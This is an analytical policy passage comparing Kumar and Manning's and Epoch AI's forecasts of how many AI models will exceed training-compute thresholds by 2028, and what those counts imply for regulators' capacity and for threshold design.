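Kumar and Manning's intervals contain every past count they checked, from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. In its own test, Epoch AI withheld the later data. Its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019.

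Kumar and Manning also tried other assumptions, but they print identical results for a larger training share and for more compute going to small models. The results fit the larger training share, because the 2024 count doubles along with it. That change raises their median count for 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 from 81 to 105, so this disputed input explains a good part of the gap.

Suppose a regulator sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and can supervise 100 models by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's interval implies a chance of about 28% that more than 100 models will exceed the threshold by then. In Epoch AI's median scenario, more than 100 do. A regulator that hires only enough staff for Kumar and Manning's median of 81 models would be short of staff under either forecast if a few more companies than expected train large models.

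Both forecasts probably undercount models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, because they cover only notable models. When Epoch AI compared its lists, it found at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. By the end of 2028, 10²⁵ FLOP will be about as far below the largest models as 10²³ FLOP was at the time of that comparison. If the same ratio holds, Kumar and Manning's count of 165 models would rise to more than 600. Modified versions of existing models could add more, because the EU's guidelines can treat a modified version as a new model if the modification uses over a third of the original model's compute.

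Raising the threshold tenfold would keep the number of covered models small for a while. Kumar and Manning expect only 27 models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 9 to 56), but Epoch AI's median scenario has more than 100 by the end of 2029. The regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning expect that rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year, whether compute grows quickly or slowly. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one, and the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest training run used.

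Developers no longer publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders can't yet tell whether 24 or 30 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. Requiring developers to report training compute to the regulator would make a relative threshold workable and show which forecast was closer.
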